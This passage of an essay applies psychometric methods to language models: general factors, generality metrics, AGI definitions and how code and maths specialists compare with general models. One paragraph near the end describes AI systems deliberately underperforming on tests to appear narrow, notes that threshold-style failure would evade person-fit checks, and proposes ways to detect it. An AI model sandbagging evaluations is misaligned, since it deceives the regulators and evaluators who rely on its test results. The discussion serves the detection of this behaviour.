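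The dispute does not settle whether language models have a general ability inside them. Evidence from populations can support the claim that they do, just as comparisons between smokers and non-smokers helped to show that smoking causes cancer in individuals. But as Borsboom and Haslbeck argue, such evidence needs a theory of what happens in the individual to connect it to claims about individuals. For language models, that would be a theory of how training in one domain affects the others.

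### Factor score indeterminacy

A model's scores do not fully determine its position on the factor. In the five-benchmark example, each standardised score is 0.84 times the factor plus a part specific to that benchmark. This gives five equations with six unknowns, the factor and the five specific parts. For the even model, a factor value of 1.0 with specific parts of 0.16 each reproduces all five scores exactly, but a factor value of 1.4 with specific parts of −0.17 each does too.

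This is called factor score indeterminacy. Across a whole sample, the specific parts must also be uncorrelated with the factor and with one another, which narrows the possible sets of factor values but still leaves infinitely many. The psychometrician Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that two equally valid sets can have a correlation as low as 2ρ² − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the factor and its best estimate from the scores.

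In the example, ρ² is 0.92, so any two valid sets correlate at 0.84 or more. If the benchmarks correlated at only 0.3, ρ² would be 0.68 and the minimum correlation between sets would fall to 0.36. Some models could then be well above average in one set and below average in the other. Adding benchmarks that measure the same factor solves this problem, but testing more models does not.

In the example, a single model's factor value has a standard error of 0.28, so an estimate of 1.10 has a 95% range of about 0.55 to 1.65. The standard error depends only on the loadings, so it is the same for the even model, the uneven model and the specialist, and cannot be used to detect an unusual profile.

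Principal components avoid the problem, because a component score is a weighted sum of the test scores. As Borsboom (2006) points out, test scores produce a principal component score in much the same way as answers to single questions produce a total. A high component score summarises a model's good results, so it would be circular to give it as their cause.

### Identical benchmark scores, different abilities

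The separate scores in the five-benchmark table show which model is the specialist. However, in a proposition in *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues argue that if a bifactor model describes the data better than a separate ability for each benchmark, two models can have identical scores on every benchmark and still differ in their general and benchmark-specific abilities.

Suppose each benchmark has 100 questions, half of which depend mainly on general ability and half on a skill specific to that benchmark. Model A correctly answers 40 of the general questions and 20 of the specific ones, while Model B correctly answers 20 of the general questions and 40 of the specific ones, so both score 60%. If this pattern holds on all six benchmarks of the leaderboard, A and B have the same score on every benchmark, but A has more general ability.

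A and B are equally broad on the six benchmarks. They would probably differ on a seventh, where A's general ability would still help and B's six specific skills would not. The proposition is only that such pairs can exist, and it does not cover how common they are.

Jo and Wilson (2026) also point out in *Position* that averaging a model's answers treats every question as equally informative about its ability, whereas item response theory gives more weight to questions with higher discrimination. If one model correctly answers two questions with a discrimination of 2, and another correctly answers two with a discrimination of 0.5, their weighted totals are 4 and 1, so their estimated abilities differ even though their accuracy is the same.

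Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state which theory of capability they are using, and some of the theories they list do not rank test takers on a scale. Cognitive diagnostic models, for instance, describe each test taker by the skills it has mastered. With five skills there are 32 possible descriptions, and a count of skills would not distinguish between the ten that contain exactly two.

### General intelligence as a property of a population

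A proposed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also uses the general factor. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) describe AGI as a reflection of the variance that AI systems' performances share, whereas many people use the term for human-level AI. Ilić and Gignac explain that psychologists find general intelligence among people at all levels of ability, so AGI should likewise refer to the positive manifold and not to a high level of performance.

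By this definition, a single system can't have or lack AGI, because a positive manifold requires several systems that differ from one another. This has odd consequences if "general" is supposed to describe the system itself. If only one AI existed, there would be no AGI, even if it could do every task people can do. A population of weak models would show AGI if their scores all correlated positively. Adding enough specialists to a sample can remove the positive manifold, so AGI could disappear without any system changing.

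Psychologists define human general intelligence in the same way and still give individuals scores. Ilić and Gignac similarly suggest that researchers could measure levels of AGI across systems. But such a level would be a factor score, which doesn't distinguish the even model from the uneven one.

Gignac and Szodorai's definition of artificial intelligence, as opposed to artificial general intelligence, does apply to a single system. They define it as a system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. The goal must be novel because success at tasks that a system has learned or practised is achievement or expertise, not intelligence. They conclude that there is more evidence of artificial achievement and expertise than of artificial intelligence, because developers may have trained current systems on material similar to the tests.

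IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, illustrates the distinction. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued at the time that Watson would probably do badly on reasoning tasks because it was built for the quiz. Ilić and Gignac recount that Detterman proposed testing computers on a new set of intelligence tests written by experts. In the easier version, developers could supply data and algorithms for the tests after they were written. In the harder version, the computer could use only what its developers had already programmed.

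A test like the harder version can reveal something about a single system without comparing it to others. But the ability to solve novel problems is separate from breadth. A system could solve completely new problems in mathematics and be unable to do anything else, while another could succeed in a hundred fields through practice.

### When a few scores predict the rest

Defenders of the factor can fairly reply that uneven profiles, though possible, are rare among the models used to find the factor if that factor is strong. If a new model resembles those models, a high factor score is strong evidence that it does well on the whole battery.

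The table shows how good this evidence can be by giving the probability that a model is above average on all five benchmarks, assuming a single factor, equal loadings and normally distributed scores.

| Loading of each benchmark | Model one standard deviation above average on the factor | Model two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19% | 52% |
| 0.84 | 72% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

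The loading in the middle row corresponds to correlations of 0.7 and is close to Ilić and Gignac's average of 0.81. With such loadings, a few results also predict the missing ones well. If a model scores +2 on four benchmarks, its expected score on the fifth is 1.8, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 3.0, so the fifth score is almost certain to be above average. For generalists, then, inferring broad ability from a high factor score is usually sound.

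The prediction fails for the specialist in the earlier example. Its score of +6 on one benchmark predicts a score of 4.2 on each of the others, but it actually scores −1, an error of about seven standard deviations. The formula is correct for the sampled population, but the specialist doesn't belong to it.

The reply can still apply to some specialists, depending partly on which scores are available. In the earlier battery of three mathematics and three language benchmarks, each benchmark has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.5 on its group factor. The three mathematics scores together explain only 29% of the variance in a language score, and even an unlimited number of mathematics benchmarks would explain only 32%. Strong results within the speciality are therefore weak evidence about other domains, even for an ordinary member of the population.

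Specialisation must also have left the relations between abilities roughly intact, and correlations among generalists can't show whether it has. The benchmarks must also measure the same ability in specialists as in generalists, which has to be tested separately.

A general-purpose model with some extra training on code could meet these conditions. Evaluators could test it on several benchmarks outside programming and compare the results with the factor's predictions. If the results match, evaluators can reasonably use the factor to predict the model's scores on similar, untested benchmarks. If the only available scores are on programming, or if the results elsewhere are far below the predictions, the factor gives no good reason to expect broad ability.

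## Which statistics can show whether one system is general or narrow?

A factor score summarizes a system's results as a single level, so evidence of breadth has to come from how the results vary around that level. Several statistics describe this variation, but they need different data, and most can have the same value for a narrow system and a broad one.

### Residual spread and distance

The simplest candidate uses the residual profile, which is what remains of a model's scores after subtracting the scores that its factor score predicts. In the battery of five benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, the profiles (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 0, 0, 0) have the same factor score, 1.10. Multiplying it by the loading of 0.84 gives a predicted score of 0.92 on every benchmark. The even model's residuals are all 0.08, while the uneven model's are 3.08, 0.08 and three times −0.92. The residual spread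 is their standard deviation:

spread = √(Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)² / *k*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the residual on benchmark *i*, *r̄* is the mean residual and *k* is the number of benchmarks. The spread is 0 for the even model, √(12/5) ≈ 1.55 for the uneven one and about 0.5 for a typical member of the population.

The spread treats all benchmarks alike, although a large residual is more surprising on a benchmark that the factor predicts well. A weighted distance corrects for this by dividing each squared residual by the benchmark's unexplained variance, ψ:

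*D*² = Σ(*z*ᵢ − λᵢ*f*)² / ψᵢ

The *z*ᵢ are the standardised scores, the λᵢ are the loadings, and *f* is the factor value that minimises *D*². A residual of 1 adds about 10 to *D*² on a benchmark with a loading of 0.95, but only 1.3 on one with a loading of 0.5. With five benchmarks and normally distributed scores, *D*² averages 4 and exceeds 9.5 for 5% of ordinary models.

| Profile | Scores | Residual spread | *D*² |
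|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.55 | 40 |
| Specialist | 6, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2.80 | 131 |
| Weak everywhere | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| One gap | −6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.80 | 131 |

Both statistics separate the specialist from the even model, but the last two rows show their limits. A model that is bad at everything has a perfectly even profile, and a broad model with one serious gap gets the same values as the specialist. A large distance shows that a profile is unusual for the population, but an evaluator still has to look at which scores are high and which are low to find out whether the system is narrow.

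*D*² gives the least weight to residuals on benchmarks with low loadings. These benchmarks are often the ones least like the rest of the battery, so they may be the best places to look for a lack of breadth. Including many specialists in the sample also increases the unexplained variance, which makes other specialists look ordinary. It is therefore better to estimate the loadings and variances from generalists only.

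### Unexpected right and wrong answers

Person-fit statistics apply the same idea to single questions. Item response theory gives the probability *P*ᵢ that a system of a given ability will answer question *i* correctly. A common statistic, *l*_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the actual answers, where *x*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

*l* = Σ[*x*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ + (1 − *x*ᵢ) ln(1 − *P*ᵢ)]

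Subtracting the expected value of *l* and dividing by its standard deviation gives *l*_z. Strongly negative values mean that the system missed questions it was expected to get right, correctly answered questions it was expected to miss, or both.

Suppose a test has five easy questions, each with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and five hard ones, each with a 10% chance. One system answers all the easy questions and none of the hard ones correctly. Another gets three easy and two hard ones right. Both have five correct answers, so they have the same estimated ability if all the questions have the same discrimination. The expected log-likelihood is −3.25, with a standard deviation of 2.08. The first system's log-likelihood is −1.05, so its *l*_z is 1.1. The second system's is −9.84, so its *l*_z is −3.2, well below the common cut-off of about −1.6.

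A specialist that solves hard programming questions but fails easy history questions would get a very negative *l*_z, but so would systems with different problems. For example, a system can succeed unexpectedly because it was trained on leaked answers, or fail unexpectedly because the answer format is unfamiliar. Jo and Wilson point out that the usual models treat errors as random, whereas an AI system's errors also depend systematically on the wording of a question, the system's settings and the surrounding text.

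Faulty questions may also produce an odd pattern of answers. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) took three sets of six models, ordered each set from weakest to strongest, and collected 20 answers from each model to each question. They then flagged questions on which success fell unusually sharply as models got stronger, using a test designed to flag at most about 5% of sound questions. Depending on the set, they flagged 48–58% of the questions in GPQA, 27–32% in MMLU and 4–8% in MATH. A flag is a reason to inspect a question and does not prove that it is faulty. Still, an odd pattern of answers on GPQA is weaker evidence about a system than the same pattern on MATH.

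### General and specific scores

A bifactor model estimates a general score and a separate score for each group of benchmarks, so it can show whether a system is unusual and on which group. In the earlier battery of three mathematics and three language benchmarks (general loadings of 0.7, group loadings of 0.5), a model that scores 1.5 on all six benchmarks has the same average as a mathematics specialist that scores 3 on the mathematics benchmarks and 0 on the language ones.

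| Model | General score | Mathematics-specific score | Language-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics specialist | 1.6 | 2.8 | −1.7 |

The systems have identical general scores, but their specific scores show which one is the specialist. However, each specific score in this example has a reliability of only 0.47, compared with 0.74 for the general score. The difference between the two specific scores is more reliable than either alone, at 0.74, because general ability cancels out of it.

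A specific score can also be computed only for domains with enough benchmarks. If the set of benchmarks has no test of spatial reasoning, a system with no spatial ability can have an ordinary score on every factor.

### Success plotted against difficulty

Every system fails at some tasks, and failing only at the hardest ones is different from failing at a whole kind of task. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, give the example of a calculator. One that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, but an ordinary pocket calculator is general for multiplication even though very large numbers exceed its capacity. They therefore measured how much a system's results vary among tasks of equal difficulty:

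generality = 1 / Σ(variance of the system's results at each difficulty level)

They applied the formula to about 40 techniques for playing Atari games and 23 programs from a video game competition. Generality was almost unrelated to ability, with correlations of −0.16 and −0.03. A cruder measure, the inverse of the variance across all games, had correlations of −0.68 and −0.84 with ability, so stronger systems tended to score lower on it. They derived difficulty from the competing systems' results, so adding new systems could change an old one's generality.

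Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) removed this dependence in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Their version can use a difficulty measure taken from the task itself, such as the size of a maze. If ψ(*h*) is the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, then:

- capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*)d*h*
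- the first moment is *M* = ∫*h*ψ(*h*)d*h*
- spread is *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)
- generality is 1/*S*

When a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The table shows the formulas applied to three systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| System | Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
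| A | 100% up to difficulty 4, 50% from 4 to 6, then 0% | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | 10% at every difficulty | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

For A, *M* is 8 + 5 = 13, so *S*² is 26 − 25 = 1. For B, *M* is 25, so *S*² is 50 − 25 = 25. A and B have equal capability, but A is five times as general.

System B could solve every task in five of ten domains, and system C every task in only one. C would then clearly be narrower, yet its generality is higher. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that success is unrelated to difficulty, and both B and C have a value of 0. Neither version depends on the number of domains in which a system succeeds. A system that solved a random half of the tasks in every domain would have the same curve as B.

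The results for people, animals and machines cover a wide range of tests:

| Test | Test takers | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
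| Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |

In the maze test, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but some people were still highly general. This is direct evidence that individual generality and a strong general factor are different. In the letter series, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most people, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones with other patterns.

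The averages in the table can't be used to rank species, because each test has its own difficulty measure. For the orangutans and the Atari games, difficulty came from the test takers' own results, which probably raises the average. Several tests also contain only one kind of task. Someone with high generality on mazes reliably solves the easier mazes, which is little evidence of their breadth on other kinds of task.

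An older objection, made in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), is that no difficulty scale is valid for all agents when some of them specialise, because success then depends on the kind of problem as well as its difficulty. Giving each agent its own scale would defeat the purpose, because every system would count as perfectly general if difficulty were defined by what that system fails at.

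### Profiles that need no population

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use 18 difficulty scales instead of one. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. Written rubrics define levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

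To measure one ability, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, then fit a curve of success against the level of the demand. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and testing other models would not change that figure. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the scales, adds that factor analysis misses any ability that all the models in a sample share or all of them lack, because such an ability doesn't contribute to the differences between them.

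In profiles of 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic, quantities and understanding other minds. A predictor that used the 18 demands and the chance of guessing correctly could also estimate whether a model would answer a question correctly. Its average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

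The method is less reliable for very capable systems. Few questions reach level 5, so the researchers fix the curve at zero success at level 20 and give this artificial point half the total weight. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, but in May the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still showed only the original 15 models.

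*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult instead. It divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and scores each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
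| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is capped at 10 points, so a system that is superhuman at mathematics and incapable of anything else gets only 10. This avoids the main weakness of a factor score. The table also shows why unevenness is a poor measure of narrowness. GPT-5 has points in nine abilities and GPT-4 in six, but the standard deviation of the ten scores is higher for GPT-5 (3.1 compared with 2.7).

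*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% could still be unable to form lasting memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. A geometric mean would instead give both models zero, whatever their other strengths, because neither has any points for memory storage. The grading also involves judgement, so different people could reach different totals. The project's website gives the same two totals as the paper, and neither covers the systems of late 2026.

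### Where to draw the line

None of these measures has a natural boundary between narrow and general. A statistical threshold such as 9.5 for *D*² flags 5% of ordinary models by design, whether the population is broad or narrow. A rule based on abilities requires at least two choices: how good a system must be for an ability to count, and how many abilities must count for the system to be general. Different choices can classify the same ten scores differently.

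| Minimum for an ability to count | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any points | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| At least 5 points | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| At least 8 points | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

If a system counts as general when it has more than half of the abilities, both models are general under the first minimum and neither is under the second. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one proposal with two categories, narrow and general, and another with five levels of generality. The fourth level requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains. More levels give a finer description, but a law that restricts general systems still has to specify the level at which the restriction begins.

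Psychometricians can estimate how many systems a given cut-off would misclassify. But whether it is worse to restrict a harmless specialist or to exempt a dangerous generalist is a political question. A legislature or an accountable regulator is therefore better placed to set the cut-off than a developer whose product depends on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that fixing the domains in advance prevents a system from passing on a favourable subset of them. It also distinguishes the theory of human abilities, which predates the dispute over AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the results.

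Whether a system is classified as general or narrow can depend entirely on the choice of domains. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities come from a list of 16, with six physical or sensory ones left out. By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight in its generality score to sensory and motor skills. A system with full marks in every cognitive domain and no physical skills would get 0.5 out of 1 on that score, but the lack of physical skills would not lower its results in the ten-ability profile. The residual spread also depends on the choice of domains, since a system specialized in mathematics could have a spread of zero if it were tested on five mathematics benchmarks.

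Measurement error tends to make systems look uneven. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. If models' scores on that benchmark have a standard deviation of ten points, the error is half a standard deviation. Across five such benchmarks, a perfectly even model would show a residual spread of about 0.45 standard deviations. Evaluators should therefore report a range for the spread and avoid a firm verdict when that range includes the cut-off.

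Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. If the law restricts general systems, developers have a reason to make their systems look narrow, and a sufficiently capable system might also answer badly on purpose during a test. A model that scores 1 on all five benchmarks could raise its *D*² from 0 to 24 by lowering four of those scores to −2. Person-fit statistics might catch careless underperformance, such as random failures on easy questions, but they would miss a system that failed every question above a chosen difficulty, because its answers would look like those of a weaker system.

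Evaluators can look for signs that a system is scoring low on purpose. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, so a score of 5 suggests that the system can recognise the right answers and is avoiding them. Evaluators can also train a copy of the system briefly on the weak domain and see whether its scores rise much faster than new learning would explain. High scores are harder to fake, provided the test questions were not in the training data, so good results in many domains are stronger evidence that a system is general than poor results are that it is narrow.

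## Where do models specialised in code or mathematics fall?

Models that specialise in code or mathematics are the easiest specialists to compare with generalists, because they read and write text and can take the same benchmarks. Many are general models that developers have trained further on material from one domain. The same few dimensions describe their scores and those of generalists, but the general factor is only one of these dimensions. Some specialists lose general ability during this further training, but others don't, and a low general score is not enough to identify a specialist.

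### Code models among 77 base models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 base models (those without instruction tuning) from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes built in the same way, such as Meta's Llama 2. Four of the families, with 14 models between them, specialise in code: Code Llama, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder. The eight benchmarks included HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for arithmetic. The other six covered general knowledge, common sense and truthfulness.

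The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third emphasised mainly programming. Ruan and colleagues therefore call them general, reasoning and programming capability, respectively.

In the earlier example with two scores, the general factor disappeared when specialists made up a fifth of the sample. Here they make up 18%, but the general component is still strong, probably because the models vary so widely in ability. Scores on HellaSwag range from 27% for a model with 70 million parameters to 89% for one with 180 billion, and specialisation shifts scores by much less than that. The 80% figure is not directly comparable with the percentages from other studies, because Ruan and colleagues did not standardise the scores.

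Because three dimensions explain 97% of the variance, there is a limit to how far the code models can lie outside them. Even if the 14 code models accounted for all of the remaining 3%, their average squared distance from the three-dimensional space would be only about a sixth of the average model's squared distance from the mean (0.03 × 77/14 ≈ 0.17). The first component alone does not limit their distance this tightly, because it leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the code models could account for all of it.

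### Compute, capability and scores

Ruan and colleagues use the components to connect the computation spent on training with results on benchmarks. Their model has three equations:

- *S* ≈ θ_f log(*C*) + ν_f
- *B*ᵢ ≈ γᵢᵀ*S*
- σ⁻¹(*E*) ≈ βᵀ*S* + α

*C* is the model's training compute, and *S* is the list of its capabilities, here its three component scores. *B*ᵢ is its result on standard benchmark *i*, and *E* is its error rate on a more complex task. The function σ⁻¹ converts a rate to a logit. The weights γ, β and α are the same for every model. θ_f and ν_f differ between families and describe how efficiently a family turns compute into each capability.

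In this model, a code specialist is therefore a member of a family that gains a lot of programming capability from its compute and less of other capabilities, rather than a separate kind of system. Within each family, including StarCoder, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (*R*² above 0.9), so larger specialists are more capable in general, as larger generalists are.

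The published scores show how the efficiencies differ. StarCoder's developers trained it on code from the start. Between its 1-billion and 15.5-billion-parameter versions, each tenfold increase in compute added about 16 points on HumanEval and 11 on HellaSwag. In Pythia, a family of general models, each tenfold increase between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters added 7 points on HumanEval and 19 on HellaSwag.

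The next table compares three models with similar amounts of training compute. Code Llama started as Llama 2 and then received further training, mostly on code.

| | Llama 2 7B (general) | Code Llama 7B (general, then code) | StarCoderBase 15.5B (code from the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²¹ operations) | 84 | 106 | 93 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 43.8% | 31.1% | 32.1% |
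| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.1% | 39.9% | 30.3% |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 77.7% | 60.8% | 47.2% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 74.0% | 64.0% | 55.8% |

The two code models are almost equal at programming, but Code Llama retained much more common-sense reasoning ability. StarCoderBase scores only about six percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing on WinoGrande's two-option questions. A specialist's breadth thus depends on its starting point as well as its speciality.

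The smaller components explain little of the variance, but they can still matter a great deal for predicting performance on particular tasks. Ruan and colleagues used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. Programming capability was especially important for these tasks. Across their prediction tasks, using three components gave the most robust results.

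### Specialists and the models they came from

Comparing a specialist with the general model it came from removes most differences in architecture and early training. The next table shows three of the comparisons possible with Ruan and colleagues' data, two for Code Llama and one for Lemur, which its developers made by training Llama 2 70B on a further 90 billion tokens (pieces of text), mainly code. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, but they have scores on the same broad set of tests as the general models they came from. Each column gives the specialist's score minus the general model's, in percentage points. The spread is the standard deviation of these differences.

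| | Code Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B | Code Llama 70B and Llama 2 70B | Lemur 70B and Llama 2 70B (chat versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +20.7 | +25.0 | +27.4 |
| MMLU | −12.7 | −10.2 | +2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | −13.1 | −10.6 | +2.4 |
| HellaSwag | −16.9 | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| WinoGrande | −10.0 | −8.5 | +1.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.2 | −5.1 | +3.8 |
| XWinograd (pronouns in several languages) | −2.5 | −4.9 | not tested |
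| Average change | −5.1 | −3.3 | +6.2 |
| Average change without HumanEval | −9.4 | −8.1 | +1.9 |
| Spread of the changes | 11.8 | 11.8 | 9.6 |

In both Code Llama pairs, programming scores improved while all other scores got worse, a split that the average change mostly hides. Specialisation therefore did more than move the models along the general factor, which would have made all their scores rise or fall together.

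Lemur gained even more at programming and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Its spread is nearly as large as Code Llama's, although it is at least as broad as the general model. The difference from Code Llama probably comes from the amount and mixture of extra training. Code Llama 70B was trained on about a trillion extra tokens, more than ten times as many as Lemur. The two chat models in the last column also had different instruction tuning, which may explain some of the gains.

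The Code Llama models score much higher on programming than some unrelated general models with similar scores on other benchmarks. On the six benchmarks other than HumanEval, Code Llama 7B is within five points of BLOOM 7B, an older general model, but it scores 34% on HumanEval, compared with 5% for BLOOM. Code Llama 70B is similarly close to Yi-6B, a general model less than a tenth of its size, but scores 55% on HumanEval, compared with 16% for Yi-6B. A ranking on the general factor would place each Code Llama model near the general model it is compared with here, or somewhat above it, and would not show the difference in programming.

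A large code model can still outscore a smaller general model outside programming. Code Llama 70B beats Llama 2 7B on all seven benchmarks in the table, six of which don't test programming. A rule that exempted code specialists as narrow would therefore exempt the stronger of these two models.

Unmatched comparisons can confuse the two effects. For example, *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (2025) found that Code Llama 34B was about 5 to 7 points ahead of general models even in common-sense reasoning, and presented this as evidence that learning to code helps with language. But the general models it names had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, one of them, Mistral 7B, beats Code Llama 34B on both HellaSwag (83% to 76%) and WinoGrande (79% to 74%).

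More recently, *Metric Calculating Benchmark* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the code and mathematics models of the same generation. The models had to follow complicated instructions for calculations, with answers that a program can check. Both specialists did worse overall than the general model. The mathematics model was much worse at handling instructions. The code model was better on that measure but mostly worse on another, possibly because it had become worse at analysing the requirements. Specialisation can therefore weaken a skill that the speciality seems to need, but a single benchmark can't show how broad the losses are.

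Two reasoning models, however, which work through a problem at length before answering, have the highest scores on the general component among the 19 models in Krakauer's data. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 both score 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 86 for GPT-4o and 58 for GPT-4. Developers trained these reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming, so specialised training can go together with a very high general score. But four of the five benchmarks behind this score test mathematics, programming or science, so it would not reveal whether the training had made the models worse at, say, understanding everyday scenes.

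### Domain-tuned models on a public leaderboard

A few pairs cannot show what is typical. Hardy and colleagues estimated the average effect of different kinds of training among the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, controlling for model size, contributor and prompt format. They estimated effects on the general factor and on the part of each benchmark's scores that that factor does not explain.

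| Type of model | Effect on the general factor | Reliability of that effect | Effect on the MATH-specific factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged from other models | −0.65 | 0.89 | −0.58 |
| Tuned for chat | −1.05 | 0.64 | −0.92 |
| Tuned for a specific domain | −1.16 | 0.98 | −0.43 |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 | 0.76 | −0.61 |
| Continuously pretrained | −1.51 | 0.99 | −0.74 |

All five effects, including the −1.16 for domain-tuned models, are relative to a reference category outside these five types, which is how all five can be negative. The types can be compared only by the differences between rows, which do not depend on the reference category, so the −1.16 is not in itself a large penalty for specialising.

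Domain-tuned models score 0.03 higher on the general factor than models with pretraining only, and 0.35 higher than continuously pretrained models, whose pretraining was extended after the original run. In the same analysis, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the general factor by 1.05, so a gap of 0.35 equals the effect of slightly more than doubling a model's size. A regulator who classified models as specialised because of a low general score would therefore also include many ordinary base models.

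The reliability compares the squared effect with how much the effect varied when Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis with other questions. A reliability of 0.98 implies that the effect for domain-tuned models (−1.16) typically varied by about 0.17, while 0.76 implies that the effect for pretrained models (−1.19) varied by about 0.67. The effect for domain-tuned models is therefore stable, but the difference of 0.03 between the two effects is far too small to interpret.

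The effects on the separate benchmarks don't form a typical specialist profile either. The effects for domain-tuned and pretrained-only models differ by less than 0.1 on four of the six benchmarks. Domain-tuned models are 0.18 higher on the factor specific to MATH and 0.31 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. One reason may be that the domain-tuned category covers every domain. If models tuned for mathematics gain on MATH and models tuned for medicine or law lose on it, the average can be close to zero even though each model is clearly specialised.

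The labels are also imprecise. Code Llama is a general model trained further on code, so it could reasonably count as either continuously pretrained or domain-specific. Hardy and colleagues say the quality of the leaderboard's labels is unknown and warn against reading the effects as causal. Developers may, for instance, choose different starting models for domain tuning than for chat.

### Scaling laws for separate skills

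Another approach gives each model several skill scores instead of a single general score. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, model how these skills grow with size and training data. For skill *k* in family *i*, with *s* parameters and *t* training tokens:

θᵢₖ = αᵢₖ + βₖ₁ log *s* + βₖ₂ log *t* + βₖ₃ log *s* log *t*

A matrix of loadings then combines the skills into a prediction for each benchmark, and an S-shaped curve turns the prediction into a score between chance level and 100%. The last term in the equation lets the benefit of more data depend on model size.

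The slopes β are the same for all families, and only the starting level α differs, whereas Ruan and colleagues let both vary. This simpler version needs only a single small model to estimate a new family's α and predict how its larger models will score. A specialist would be a family with a high α for one skill and lower ones for others, and its advantage would be the same at every size.

Code Llama partly fits this description. On the logit scale, its lead over Llama 2 on HumanEval is 1.23 at 7 billion parameters and 1.05 at 70 billion, but its deficit on MMLU, corrected for guessing, shrinks from 1.33 to 0.55. This is only a rough check, since Code Llama 70B also received about twice as much extra training as the 7B.

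Maia Polo and colleagues applied the method to 30 families and 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They settled on three skills because this number gave the best predictions:

- reasoning, with high loadings for mathematics, science and logic puzzles
- knowledge, with high loadings for HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC
- instruction following, which depends mainly on IFEval

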